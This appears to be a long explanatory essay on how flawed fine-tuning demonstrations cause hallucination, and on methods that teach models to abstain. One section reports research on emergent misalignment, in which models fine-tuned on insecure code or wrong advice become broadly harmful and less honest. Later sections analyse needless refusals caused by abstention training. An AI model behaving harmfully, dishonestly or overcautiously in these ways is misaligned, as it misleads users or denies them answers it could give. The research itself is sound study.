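| Shared misconceptions | Most annotators write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis | The wrong answer looks better supported |
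| Biases of selection or opinion | Most annotators hold the same view on a disputed policy, or the developer keeps only long answers | The model learns the bias more precisely |

Careful people make few random mistakes on simple tasks. For *KCIF* (2024), a benchmark of simple instructions, two computer science researchers followed 75 of the instructions by hand. One got 98.67% right and the other 94.67%. Their errors included rounding a number they should have truncated. The person who supplied the human baseline for TruthfulQA gave false answers to 6% of the questions, even with internet access. The suggested time was two minutes per question, and Lin, Hilton and Evans suspect that haste caused some of these errors. Annotators who work from memory would presumably do worse.

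Model-written answers appear to contain more factual errors than answers based on human writing. For *DoG-Instruct* (2023), an annotator checked 50 examples from each of several datasets by hand, using a search engine to look up evidence. Factual errors were more common in Alpaca-GPT-4 and Evol-Instruct, which models wrote from scratch, than in LongForm and Humpback, which start from documents written by people.

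*Under the Surface* (2024) examined how such differences affect the trained model by fine-tuning Llama 2 on 10,000 examples from each of four datasets. Models trained on the two human-written sets, Dolly and Super-NaturalInstructions, scored higher than those trained on the two synthetic sets, Self-Instruct and a cleaned version of Alpaca. When the researchers read 50 test answers themselves, they found that the models trained on synthetic data hallucinated significantly more. The datasets also cover different tasks, so authorship may not explain the whole gap. Banerjee and colleagues found no such disadvantage for synthetic data, but they did not measure truthfulness.

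Some demonstrations are faulty because the prompt itself can't be answered. *Donkii* (2023) includes among its examples of errors a request to identify a bird's species with no picture attached. Any species an annotator names is a guess, and training on that answer rewards the model for guessing too.

Efforts to improve a dataset may not focus on factual accuracy. In the revisions described in *CoachLM* (2023), the most common change to an answer, at 43.7%, was to add depth or supporting explanation. Corrections of factual and arithmetical errors were among the less common changes. The added material could make the resulting model less truthful, judging by Ghosh and colleagues' experiment with shortened answers.

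Fact-checking cannot detect selection biases, such as LIMA's minimum answer length or annotators' preference for lists, because each answer may be correct. Entirely correct answers can also teach a model to guess if they often state facts the model had not already learned.

### Whether an imitator can surpass its demonstrator

If training makes a model match its demonstrators, it seems to follow that the model can never be more accurate than they are. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this claim and show how to get round it. Suppose that k people answer the same questions, that person i gives answer y to question x with probability f_i(y | x), and that each person supplies an equal share of the data. A model that fits the data perfectly learns the average of their answers:

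p(y | x) = (1/k) Σ_i f_i(y | x)

If the model draws its answers at random from p, its expected score is the average of the k demonstrators' scores, so it cannot exceed the best demonstrator's score.

Developers usually adjust p with a temperature, τ, which raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At τ = 1, p is unchanged. As τ approaches zero, the model almost always gives its most likely answer. A low temperature therefore works like a vote among the demonstrators, in which the answer with the most support wins.

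The benefit of the vote depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose 60% of annotators answer a question correctly and the other 40% are spread evenly over four wrong answers. Now suppose 60% share one misconception and 40% are right. The table shows how often a faithful imitator gives the right answer in each case.

| Annotators' answers | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | Always the likeliest answer |
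|---|---|---|---|
| 60% right, 10% for each of four wrong answers | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 40% right, 60% for one wrong answer | 40% | 31% | 0% |

Always choosing the likeliest answer raises the imitator's accuracy from 60% to 100% when annotators' errors are scattered, although it has learned nothing new, but lowers it from 40% to zero when they share a misconception. The correct answer can be the likeliest even if most annotators don't know it. If 30% know it and the rest are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only 7%.

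Lin, Hilton and Evans ran their models on TruthfulQA at temperature zero, so each token in GPT-3's false answers was the most probable one. Lowering the temperature could not have removed those answers.

Zhang and colleagues trained small models to predict the next move in human chess games, using only games by players rated below a fixed limit. Models trained with limits of 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of about 1500 when the sampling temperature was close to zero. The gain came from a few positions where a human player was likely to blunder. Different players blundered in different ways, so the good move was still the most common choice.

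The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes additional random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in this way. On positions that occurred often enough to compare, the moves in the 1500 dataset were indeed less varied. Players rated 1500 may share more of their errors, and a vote cannot correct a weakness that most of the voters share.

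Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented many facts about fictional entities, so that the facts could not have appeared in GPT-2's pretraining data, and created simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. After training on text from 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% correctly at temperature zero. The researchers made the experts' errors random and independent, but they point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a vote will not always help.

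They also describe how a model can beat the best demonstrator without a vote if people write mostly about what they know. Imagine a lawyer and a doctor who are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 70%. If each writes 90% of the demonstrations in their own field, a model that samples from the data is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of the time. The proof about averages does not apply here, because it assumes that everyone is equally likely to answer every question.

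Mistakes are harder to correct with an SFT dataset than in these experiments, because each prompt usually has too few answers for the correct ones to outnumber the wrong ones. The model has to combine evidence from related demonstrations and from pretraining instead. This may correct an occasional arithmetic slip, but it is less likely to correct a wrong date for an obscure event.

### Strong models trained on weaker models' labels

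A model may also surpass its demonstrator by using what it learned in pretraining. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training large models on labels produced by much smaller ones.

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. This is the supervisor.
2. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, errors included.
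3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the supervisor and the best achievable result the student had closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

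Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every case, but by very different amounts. On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was not much smaller, and almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. When predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

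The students also copied errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall before it had gone through the data once. Burns and colleagues estimated the damage by stopping training when accuracy against the correct labels was highest, which recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on the preference task and 15 more on the language tasks. A developer who has only the weak labels cannot choose the stopping point this way. On the language tasks, stopping according to the weak labels did about 10 points worse.

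Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. An extra loss term that rewarded the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the label, reduced copying further. With the largest student and smallest supervisor, this term raised the typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

These student models learned to choose labels or chess moves, not to write answers, so the figures do not transfer directly to supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. They do show that a supervisor's accuracy is not a strict limit on the student's. A pretrained model can learn the task from flawed examples and get right some of what its supervisor got wrong, at least if training stops before it has learned the errors too.

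### Predicting what a person would say

Human errors may be easier for a language model to learn than a small model's errors. Burns and colleagues discuss a worry from earlier theoretical work by Christiano and others, who call the bad outcome a human simulator. The argument can also be made about demonstrations.

1. A capable model can predict the true answer to many questions, and can also predict what a typical person would write.
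2. Where the annotator is right, both predictions fit the demonstration.
3. Where the annotator is predictably wrong, only the prediction of what a person would write fits.
4. So training on enough such demonstrations favours a model that predicts people over one that answers correctly.

The argument depends on the errors being systematic, because a model of human error has no advantage in predicting random slips. Even then, the advantage may be small compared with everything else the model is learning. Suppose that 5% of demonstrations contain a common misconception. A model that predicts the truth gives the misconception probability 0.01, and one that predicts what the person would write gives it 0.5. The difference in loss is 0.05 × ln 50, or about 0.2 nats per demonstration. In the invented 60-token answer from earlier, improved wording reduced the loss by 27.7 nats. The model could therefore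 learn the style of the answers in a short training run, long before it learned to reproduce their errors, which fits the finding that students copied more errors as training went on.

Larger students copied fewer errors, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold under human supervision. Their students had probably learned little about how small models go wrong, whereas a model pretrained on human text has seen many human misconceptions. The results may also be too optimistic because the students' pretraining text contained human-level work on similar tasks, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out.

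### Narrowly bad answers with broad effects

Copied errors normally affect questions like those in the training data. But in 2025 Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write code with security holes also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) stresses the control experiment, in which Betley and colleagues presented nearly identical code as material for a security course and the effect largely disappeared. The effect must therefore have depended on what the examples implied about an assistant that would write such code.

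Wrong advice has the same effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on incorrect advice about cars, careers or education. Before this training, over 95% of the model's answers to a set of test questions were aligned, meaning broadly harmless and well-intentioned. Afterwards, each version gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time. The rate was highest on questions about safety and harm, but also rose on questions about worldview and everyday relationships.

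Fine-tuning can also make a model less honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice lowered its score on MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%. MASK tests whether a model's statements match what it otherwise indicates it believes. The researchers then took a direction associated with honesty from the original model and added it to the fine-tuned model's internal activations, which raised the score to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the method. The model could hardly have recovered this way if it had lost the relevant knowledge.

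These results contradict the claim that fine-tuning transfers only style, because the model's advice and honesty changed on subjects that the demonstrations never mentioned. But they fit a broader claim that fine-tuning selects among behaviours a model has already learned. Web text includes careless and malicious writing as well as helpful writing, and a base model can continue all of it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that the misalignment depends on a small set of directions in the model's activations that exist before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during training cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how aligned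 its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why such narrow examples have such broad effects. How far the effect extends to the ordinary mistakes in an SFT dataset is also unclear. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became much less accurate and less safe when only 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect. Yet Li and colleagues improved a model's performance in mathematics by training it on solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. Those solutions were sincere attempts with many sound steps, and the security-course control suggests that apparent intent matters. A related factor may be whether the training contradicts the model's own beliefs, which *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports can induce misalignment. If that is the cause, a false demonstration may do wider damage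 when it contradicts a correct belief than when the model has no belief about the answer.

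## When the demonstrator knows what the model does not

A developer could remove every false answer from a dataset and still train a model to guess. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued this in a 2023 talk summarised by The Decoder. Goldberg (2023) set out the argument at more length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, and limited it to questions that the model must answer from memory. The argument doesn't apply when the user supplies a text that contains the answer, or asks for a story.

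Schulman compared two demonstrations. One asks for the genre of Star Wars and answers "Sci-Fi". The model saw this fact in pretraining, so the example teaches it to state what it knows. The other asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and answers "Solo". If the title never appeared in the pretraining text, the example pushes the model to produce a name it has no basis for. Both answers are correct, and nothing on the page distinguishes them. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

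1. The demonstrator answers some questions from knowledge that the model lacks.
2. The loss is lowest when the model answers such questions as readily, and in as assured a tone, as the demonstrator did.
3. Nothing in a demonstration tells the model whether it could have produced the answer from its own knowledge.
4. Therefore, when the model generalises to new questions, it gives an answer whether or not it knows one.

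Goldberg allows that the model may instead memorise the question and its answer. He considers this harmless but not very useful, though Gekhman and colleagues later cast doubt on that assumption. He also writes that the argument provably holds, which is too strong because the conclusion is about how a model generalises. A model could satisfy all three premises and still learn to answer only when it is fairly confident.

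### Why the imitator sounds as sure as the expert

The second premise rests on a standard identity. Let x be the text the demonstrator writes, and let h be something the demonstrator knows that is not in the prompt. Then

P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h)

Here P(h) is the probability the model assigns to each possibility h, and P(x | h) is how likely the demonstrator would be to write x if h were true. The model's best prediction of the text is the average of P(x | h) over the possibilities, weighted by P(h). Drawing an answer from this average is equivalent to picking one possibility at random, with probability P(h), and then writing as someone who knew it was true would write. The answer therefore has the demonstrator's assured tone without the knowledge that justified it, and readers can't tell from the answer that it rests on a random pick.

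*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) treats such delusions as a problem of cause and effect. When an expert writes "1911", the text is evidence about the date. A model trained only to predict text may carry on as if an expert had written "1911" even when it picked the year at random and the text is therefore not evidence about the date.

The mismatch can involve skills as well as facts. People who are good at mental arithmetic rarely use a calculator, so a model that imitates them will rarely use one either, even if its own arithmetic is poor. In principle, developers could fix the problem by putting everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt, but people rely on far more background knowledge than anyone could list. The model then guesses whatever the developer leaves out.

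### A guess among five years

Suppose a dataset contains many questions about when little-known bridges opened, and the annotators always give the right year. For each bridge, the model can narrow the date to five equally likely years. Its average loss on the year is lowest if it gives each of the five a probability of 20% and "I don't know" a probability of zero. That loss is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. A model that abstained half the time would give each year only 10%, and its loss would rise to ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

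The loss-minimising model therefore never abstains, and it is wrong 80% of the time even though every demonstration was correct. Lowering the temperature does not help, since no year is more likely than the others.

Whether this is a bad policy depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, which the SFT loss leaves out. Suppose a right answer scores +1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −1. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining is better. An answer with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only when p is above 50%. If wrong answers score 0, as on many benchmarks, the model should always guess.

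### When the model knows more than the annotator

An annotator may also not know an answer that the model knows. If the annotator admits not knowing, the model learns to say it doesn't know either, even though it does.

| | The model knows the answer | The model does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator knows it and answers | Learns to state what it knows | Learns to guess |
| The annotator does not know it and says so | Learns to withhold what it knows | Learns to abstain appropriately |

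According to The Decoder, Schulman said that incorrect demonstrations could also teach a model to withhold information. Withholding is usually less dangerous than guessing, but it can lead developers to underestimate how much a model has learned. A model can also waste effort if it imitates a person who looks up facts that the model has already learned.

Both kinds of mismatch can occur when one model imitates another. Goldberg warned that open models trained on GPT's answers would make up facts when asked about things only GPT knew, and would decline questions that they could have answered but GPT could not. Schulman predicted that small models trained this way, such as Alpaca, would hallucinate more. The poor trivia scores that Gudibande and colleagues measured are consistent with this, but their experiment did not separate guessing from other causes of wrong answers.

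### Whether obscurity is enough of a guide

Annotators sometimes admit ignorance, probably more often on obscure subjects. A model could learn from this to admit ignorance when a question looks obscure. This would help, but only to the extent that the model and the annotators are ignorant of the same things.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 20 of 100 obscure questions, and annotators answer 30% of such questions and decline the rest. If the annotators' knowledge is unrelated to the model's, the model minimises its loss by answering 30% of the questions it knows and 30% of those it does not. It then gives 6 known answers and 24 guesses, and withholds 14 answers it knows. It guesses much less than a model that answers all 100 questions, but most of its answers are still guesses. The real outcome should be somewhat better, since people and models learn many of their facts from the same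 texts. Goldberg calls similar rules, such as never answering questions about people, a very weak proxy for abstaining when the answer is unknown.

The model's own uncertainty should be a better guide. Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and Schulman said that models seem able to tell whether they know the answer to a simple question. He thought demonstrations could teach a model how to express doubt but not when to express it, and proposed reinforcement learning to teach it when.

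### What models fall back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested how a fine-tuned model responds when a question lies outside its knowledge. Their hypothesis is that it falls back on a "blind guess", the answer it would give if it could not see the question at all:

P_unf(y) = argmin_P Σ_{i in D_unf} L(P(y), s_i)

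D_unf is the set of unfamiliar training examples, s_i is the target for example i, and L is the loss. For SFT, the blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. If half of those examples have the answer B, the model should choose B half the time on any question it knows nothing about.

They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B with LoRA on several versions of two benchmarks. The versions differed only in the answers attached to the questions.

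| Benchmark | Answers in the training data | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | A, B, C and D equally common throughout | Approached equal probability for all four letters |
| MMLU | As above for familiar questions; half B and half C for unfamiliar ones | Approached 50% B and 50% C |
| TriviaQA (short trivia answers) | Correct answers throughout | Gave more and more wrong answers |
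| TriviaQA | Correct for familiar questions; "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones | Said "I don't know" more and more often |
| TriviaQA | The same number of "I don't know" answers, placed at random | Did not adjust its abstentions to familiarity |

The team sorted the trivia questions by having the base model try each one 12 times, and called a question unfamiliar if more than six attempts were wrong. This is close to the 50% threshold in the scoring example above. On MMLU, a question counted as unfamiliar if the base model's loss on the correct letter exceeded 0.36 nats, meaning the model gave that letter a probability below about 70%. The base model would therefore have answered some of these "unfamiliar" questions correctly more than half the time.

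The shift toward B and C is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis, because it is hard to see why a model would otherwise favour those two letters. The third row is weaker evidence, since any model that never abstains will make more mistakes on harder questions. In the published version of the paper, Kang and colleagues (2025) repeated the trivia experiments with Mistral 7B and found the same pattern.

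The models in the last two rows were trained on equally many examples of abstention, but only one learned when to abstain, because its examples were matched to what the base model got wrong. Contrary to Schulman's view, demonstrations can therefore teach a model when to express doubt as well as how, if the developer first measures what the model knows. This means the argument's third premise is true of ordinary datasets but not of SFT in general.

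It is still unclear whether the model relied on its own uncertainty or on how the questions looked, because questions that Llama-2 fails also tend to be obscure. One test would be to attach "I don't know" to the questions that a different model fails. If abstention then tracked Llama-2's own failures just as well, the appearance of the questions would probably be enough of a signal.

Reinforcement learning produced a similar fallback. The model scored +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. It increasingly abstained on unfamiliar questions when abstaining scored 0, and increasingly guessed when abstaining also scored −3.

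Longer answers make the problem harder, because a model may know only some of the facts. When Kang and colleagues asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, a model fine-tuned on plot summaries described a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy. It gave about as much detail for unfamiliar titles as for familiar ones. "I don't know" would be a poor replacement for a whole summary, and a partial answer would have to keep the facts the model knows and omit the rest. Writing such answers by hand takes a lot of work.

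### Teaching "I don't know" where the model fails

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, turned the idea of matching abstention to the model's failures into a training method:

1. The base model answers every training question once.
2. The developer compares each answer with the correct one and sorts the questions into "certain" and "uncertain".
3. The developer appends a question asking whether the model is sure of its answer, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure".
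4. The model trains on the result with the ordinary SFT loss.

In the main version, the uncertain examples keep their correct answers, so the model is still trained to produce answers it does not know, but it also learns to flag them as uncertain. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) instead uses "I don't know" as the target for such questions. It applies the method to models that look up documents before answering, so whether a model counts as knowing an answer also depends on the documents it finds.

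One of R-Tuning's tests used questions that have no answer, such as those from the SelfAware benchmark. The table gives the percentage that each model refused to answer. The prompt told the base models and the ordinarily fine-tuned ones that they could refuse.

| Model | Base | Ordinary SFT | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 18.9 | 5.2 | 91.0 |
| LLaMA 7B | 17.0 | 34.8 | 95.5 |
| LLaMA 13B | 28.0 | 12.2 | 96.6 |

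Ordinary fine-tuning made the 3B and 13B models refuse less often, as the argument predicts, but made the 7B model refuse more often. The same split appeared on two other sets of unanswerable questions. The base models already answered most of the questions, so ordinary fine-tuning did not create the habit of guessing, even if it sometimes strengthened it.

A model could score 100% on this test by refusing everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used average precision, which is high when the model is generally more confident in its correct answers than in its mistakes. On facts and exam questions, R-Tuning beat ordinary SFT in 10 of 12 comparisons. Most of the differences were small, and the three gains of 10 points or more all came from the 13B model. Six of the comparisons used subject areas absent from training, and R-Tuning won four of them, so the models had learned more than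 a list of topics to avoid.

These results don't show how often a model refuses questions it could have answered correctly. Average precision measures how well the model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, not the confidence level below which it refuses, and the paper's accuracy scores count only the questions the model answered. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and training makes it refuse 90% of the questions it would have got wrong and 20% of those it would have got right. It now gives 48 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 60% to 92%, but the user gets 12 fewer right answers. If each right answer earns a point, its total score rises from 20 to 44 when each mistake loses a point, but falls from 60 to 48 when mistakes carry no penalty.

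The labelling can itself cause needless refusals. A single attempt at each question is a noisy test of knowledge, since a model that guesses among five years will be right, and so labelled "certain", about one time in five, and a model that is usually right will sometimes answer wrongly. A variant of R-Tuning asks each question ten times and marks the half with the least consistent answers as uncertain. If the model knows the answers to 70 of every 100 questions, at least 20 of those 70 will be labelled "unsure". Consistency is also a poor test for common misconceptions, which a model may repeat all ten times.

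Goldberg expected this difficulty in 2023 and worried that models would overuse "I don't know" under both SFT and RL.

### Replacing correct answers with the model's own

A developer can also avoid the mismatch by changing who writes the demonstrations. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first tested this on short biographies. They measured accuracy with FActScore, which splits a text into individual claims and reports the percentage that are correct.

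Llama-2 7B scored 39.1 for factual accuracy when it wrote biographies from memory and 55.4 when it could look up documents. Lin and colleagues used each set-up to write biographies of 500 people, then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on the more accurate biographies was less accurate, scoring 35.7 against the other copy's 37.9. Both copies stated about 13.5 correct facts per biography, but the copy trained on the more accurate biographies added 23.7 false ones, compared with 21.8 for the other.

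The less accurate demonstrations produced the more accurate model, which fits the mismatch argument and is the opposite of what we would expect if the model inherited its errors from the demonstrations. But the difference is small, and the test covered only 183 people. The copy trained on looked-up facts also made more claims in total, so some of its extra errors may come from learning to say more.

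The full method, FLAME, applies the idea to general requests. It starts with 3,200 requests that people had answered, and a model picks out those that call for facts. For these, the base model writes new answers from its own knowledge, guided by five human examples. FLAME keeps the human answers for the other requests. The table shows the average number of right and wrong facts per biography written by Llama-2 70B.

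| Training | FActScore | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (five example biographies in the prompt) | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 | +1.8 |
| Human answers | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 | −5.7 |
| The model's own answers throughout | 48.5 | 19.6 | 20.6 | −1.0 |
| FLAME's mixture | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 | +0.4 |

After training on human answers, the model stated about 19 more facts per biography than the base model, and roughly 13 of them were wrong. This comparison is uneven because the base model had example biographies to follow, but the three trained models can be compared directly. FLAME stated about seven fewer wrong facts per biography than the model trained on human answers, and about one fewer correct fact. A model judge chose FLAME's answers over that model's 51.2% of the time, so the accuracy gain did not make FLAME less helpful by that measure. Training only on the model's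 own answers lowered the figure to 48.1%.

The benefit was smaller on FAVA, a set of 141 requests that depend on knowledge. FActScore stayed flat at about 54, and the model made 3.4 fewer errors per answer but also stated 1.9 fewer correct facts. FLAME mainly teaches a model to claim less when it is unsure, so a user who wants as many correct facts as possible may get fewer.

### Keeping only familiar examples

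Rewriting answers takes work, so a developer may prefer to discard unsuitable ones. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter called NOVA that estimates how familiar a model is with each example. The base model answers the prompt several times. NOVA measures how consistent the answers are, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates what share agree with the demonstration.

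In early experiments, choosing examples by familiarity alone reduced hallucinations but made the model worse at following instructions. The team therefore added a second ranking for quality, based on a reward model trained on expert preferences, and averaged the two rankings.

Training on the 5% of Alpaca that NOVA rated best gave a biography score of 50.3, compared with 42.4 for the whole dataset. Three other filters that did not measure familiarity gave scores between 47.9 and 48.2 with the same amount of data, so most of the gain came from using a small selected set. Only about two points can be attributed to NOVA's particular choice of examples. The model trained on NOVA's selection also stated slightly more facts than the one trained on the whole dataset, so the higher score did not come from saying less.

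It also never declined to write a biography. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that this is because filtering out unfamiliar examples removes the training to guess without adding any training to abstain.

### Softer targets for doubtful claims

Filtering throws away a whole demonstration because of a few doubtful facts. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, keep the demonstration and change the loss on those facts. A preprocessing step marks the tokens that state facts and gives each sentence a risk score between 0 and 1. A sentence that depends on a riskier one takes on the higher score. Training then minimises

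L = L_SFT + λ L_comp

where L_comp is a weighted average of −log(1 − p) over the risky factual tokens, p is the model's probability for the demonstrator's token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0.69 nats at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.99, so it mainly discourages near-certainty.

The penalty applies only if the demonstrator's token is already the model's first choice and would still be its first choice after the intended reduction. As the formula is written, a token with the maximum risk score can never meet the second condition, so the penalty acts only on less risky claims. The scores also describe how well supported a claim is, which is not quite the same as whether this model knows it.

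Xu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on answers from DeepSeek-V3. Compared with ordinary SFT, PRISM raised the average of three factual benchmarks by 0.5 points for Qwen3-4B, 2.8 for Qwen3-8B and 1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. The 0.5-point gain may be noise. Of the four values of λ they tried on Qwen3-4B, only 0.1 raised the factual average by more than a tenth of a point, and two lowered it. Stronger penalties also reduced the model's general scores. On Llama 3.1 8B, maths and programming improved, but the MMLU score fell from 50.7 to 47.7 and instruction following from 45.8 to 43.1.

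The factual benchmarks are also an indirect test of the mismatch argument, because they measure how faithfully a model uses a source more than whether it guesses when it has none. For the two sets of trivia questions, the model was given five retrieved passages, and the third benchmark checks whether a reference text supports an answer.

Xu and colleagues also ran NOVA on the same data, using a different model to rank quality. NOVA raised the factual average slightly on both Qwen models but lowered it by 4.3 points on Llama 3.1 8B, where the instruction-following score also fell by 9 points. A filter that helps one model on Alpaca may not help another model on another dataset, even when it measures familiarity separately for each.

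## What happens when fine-tuning teaches new facts

Filters such as NOVA are meant to keep unfamiliar facts out of the training data. A developer could instead keep training until the model has memorised those facts, which Goldberg considered harmless. To test that assumption, researchers must identify which facts are new to the model, train it until it has learned them, and then check whether it can still answer questions it answered correctly before. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues did this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

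### Sorting facts by what the base model knows

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns entries in the public database Wikidata into short questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues used 12 kinds of fact for training and for the main test, and set aside seven others for a separate test. No subject or answer in the training set appeared in the test set, so the model had to answer from what it learned in pretraining.

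The base model answered each question under ten prompts, each with four worked examples. For every prompt, the researchers recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four categories.

| Category | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Share of the data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
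| HighlyKnown | Right with all ten prompts | Not needed | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Right with some prompts | Not needed | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

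Gekhman and colleagues scored the answers by exact match. When they checked 100 answers that had failed to match, 10 were paraphrases of the correct answer or differed from it only in how specific they were, so a few "Unknown" facts were probably known. But the fine-tuned models never got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right, so the label is mostly accurate.

### Slow learning, then a steady loss

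Every training set had 6,142 examples, and only the share of Unknown facts varied. Training ran for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which time the model answered every training question correctly.

It learned the known examples much faster than the unknown ones. Accuracy on a separate set of development questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. As it went on to learn the rest, accuracy fell. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a linear regression:

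test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned so far, as a share of the whole training set, and U is the same for unknown examples. The fit explains 86% of the variation (R² = 0.86). If half the training set is unknown, and the model has learned 90% of the known half and 10% of the unknown half, then K is 0.45, U is 0.05, and the formula gives 39.8%. Once the model has learned everything, K and U are both 0.5 and the formula gives 36.4%. The measured accuracy for a half-unknown set was 43.0% at its best and 38.8% at the end, so the formula is two or three points too low here, but the size of the fall is about right.

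The regression alone cannot show that the new facts caused the drop in accuracy, because a model that has learned more of them has also trained for longer. Gekhman and colleagues therefore removed the examples containing facts the model didn't know and trained on the rest. Accuracy after 50 epochs was then almost as high as at its peak, so long training did little damage when the model already knew the facts.

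A small study of a software company's documentation found similar difficulty in teaching new facts, with the model learning the documentation's vocabulary better than its contents. Porwal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the 7B version of Llama-2-chat on 1,260 question-and-answer pairs about the company's programming library. The model's answers contained an average of 2.4 of the library's technical terms, compared with 1.6 in the reference answers. But of 16 functions whose purpose is hard to guess from the name, the model could describe only three, and it could not name any of those three from a description of the task.

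### Why early stopping hides the harm

When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training when accuracy peaked, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy because the model had learned so few of them by then. The next table shows accuracy when every training example came from one category. Each cell gives the percentage at the best stopping point and then after 50 epochs.

| Training examples | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions |
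|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

A model trained only on Unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown questions, which test the facts the base model knew best, when training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs. Weighted by the number of test questions in each category, this drop accounts for about four fifths of the fall in overall accuracy from 37.5% to 25.8%.

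Early stopping avoids the harm by leaving most of the new facts unlearned, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to teach them. It also requires a set of test questions to find when performance peaks, and the peak may differ between tasks if the dataset covers many. Removing unknown examples avoids these problems but still teaches no new facts. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 took findings like these into account and kept their fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

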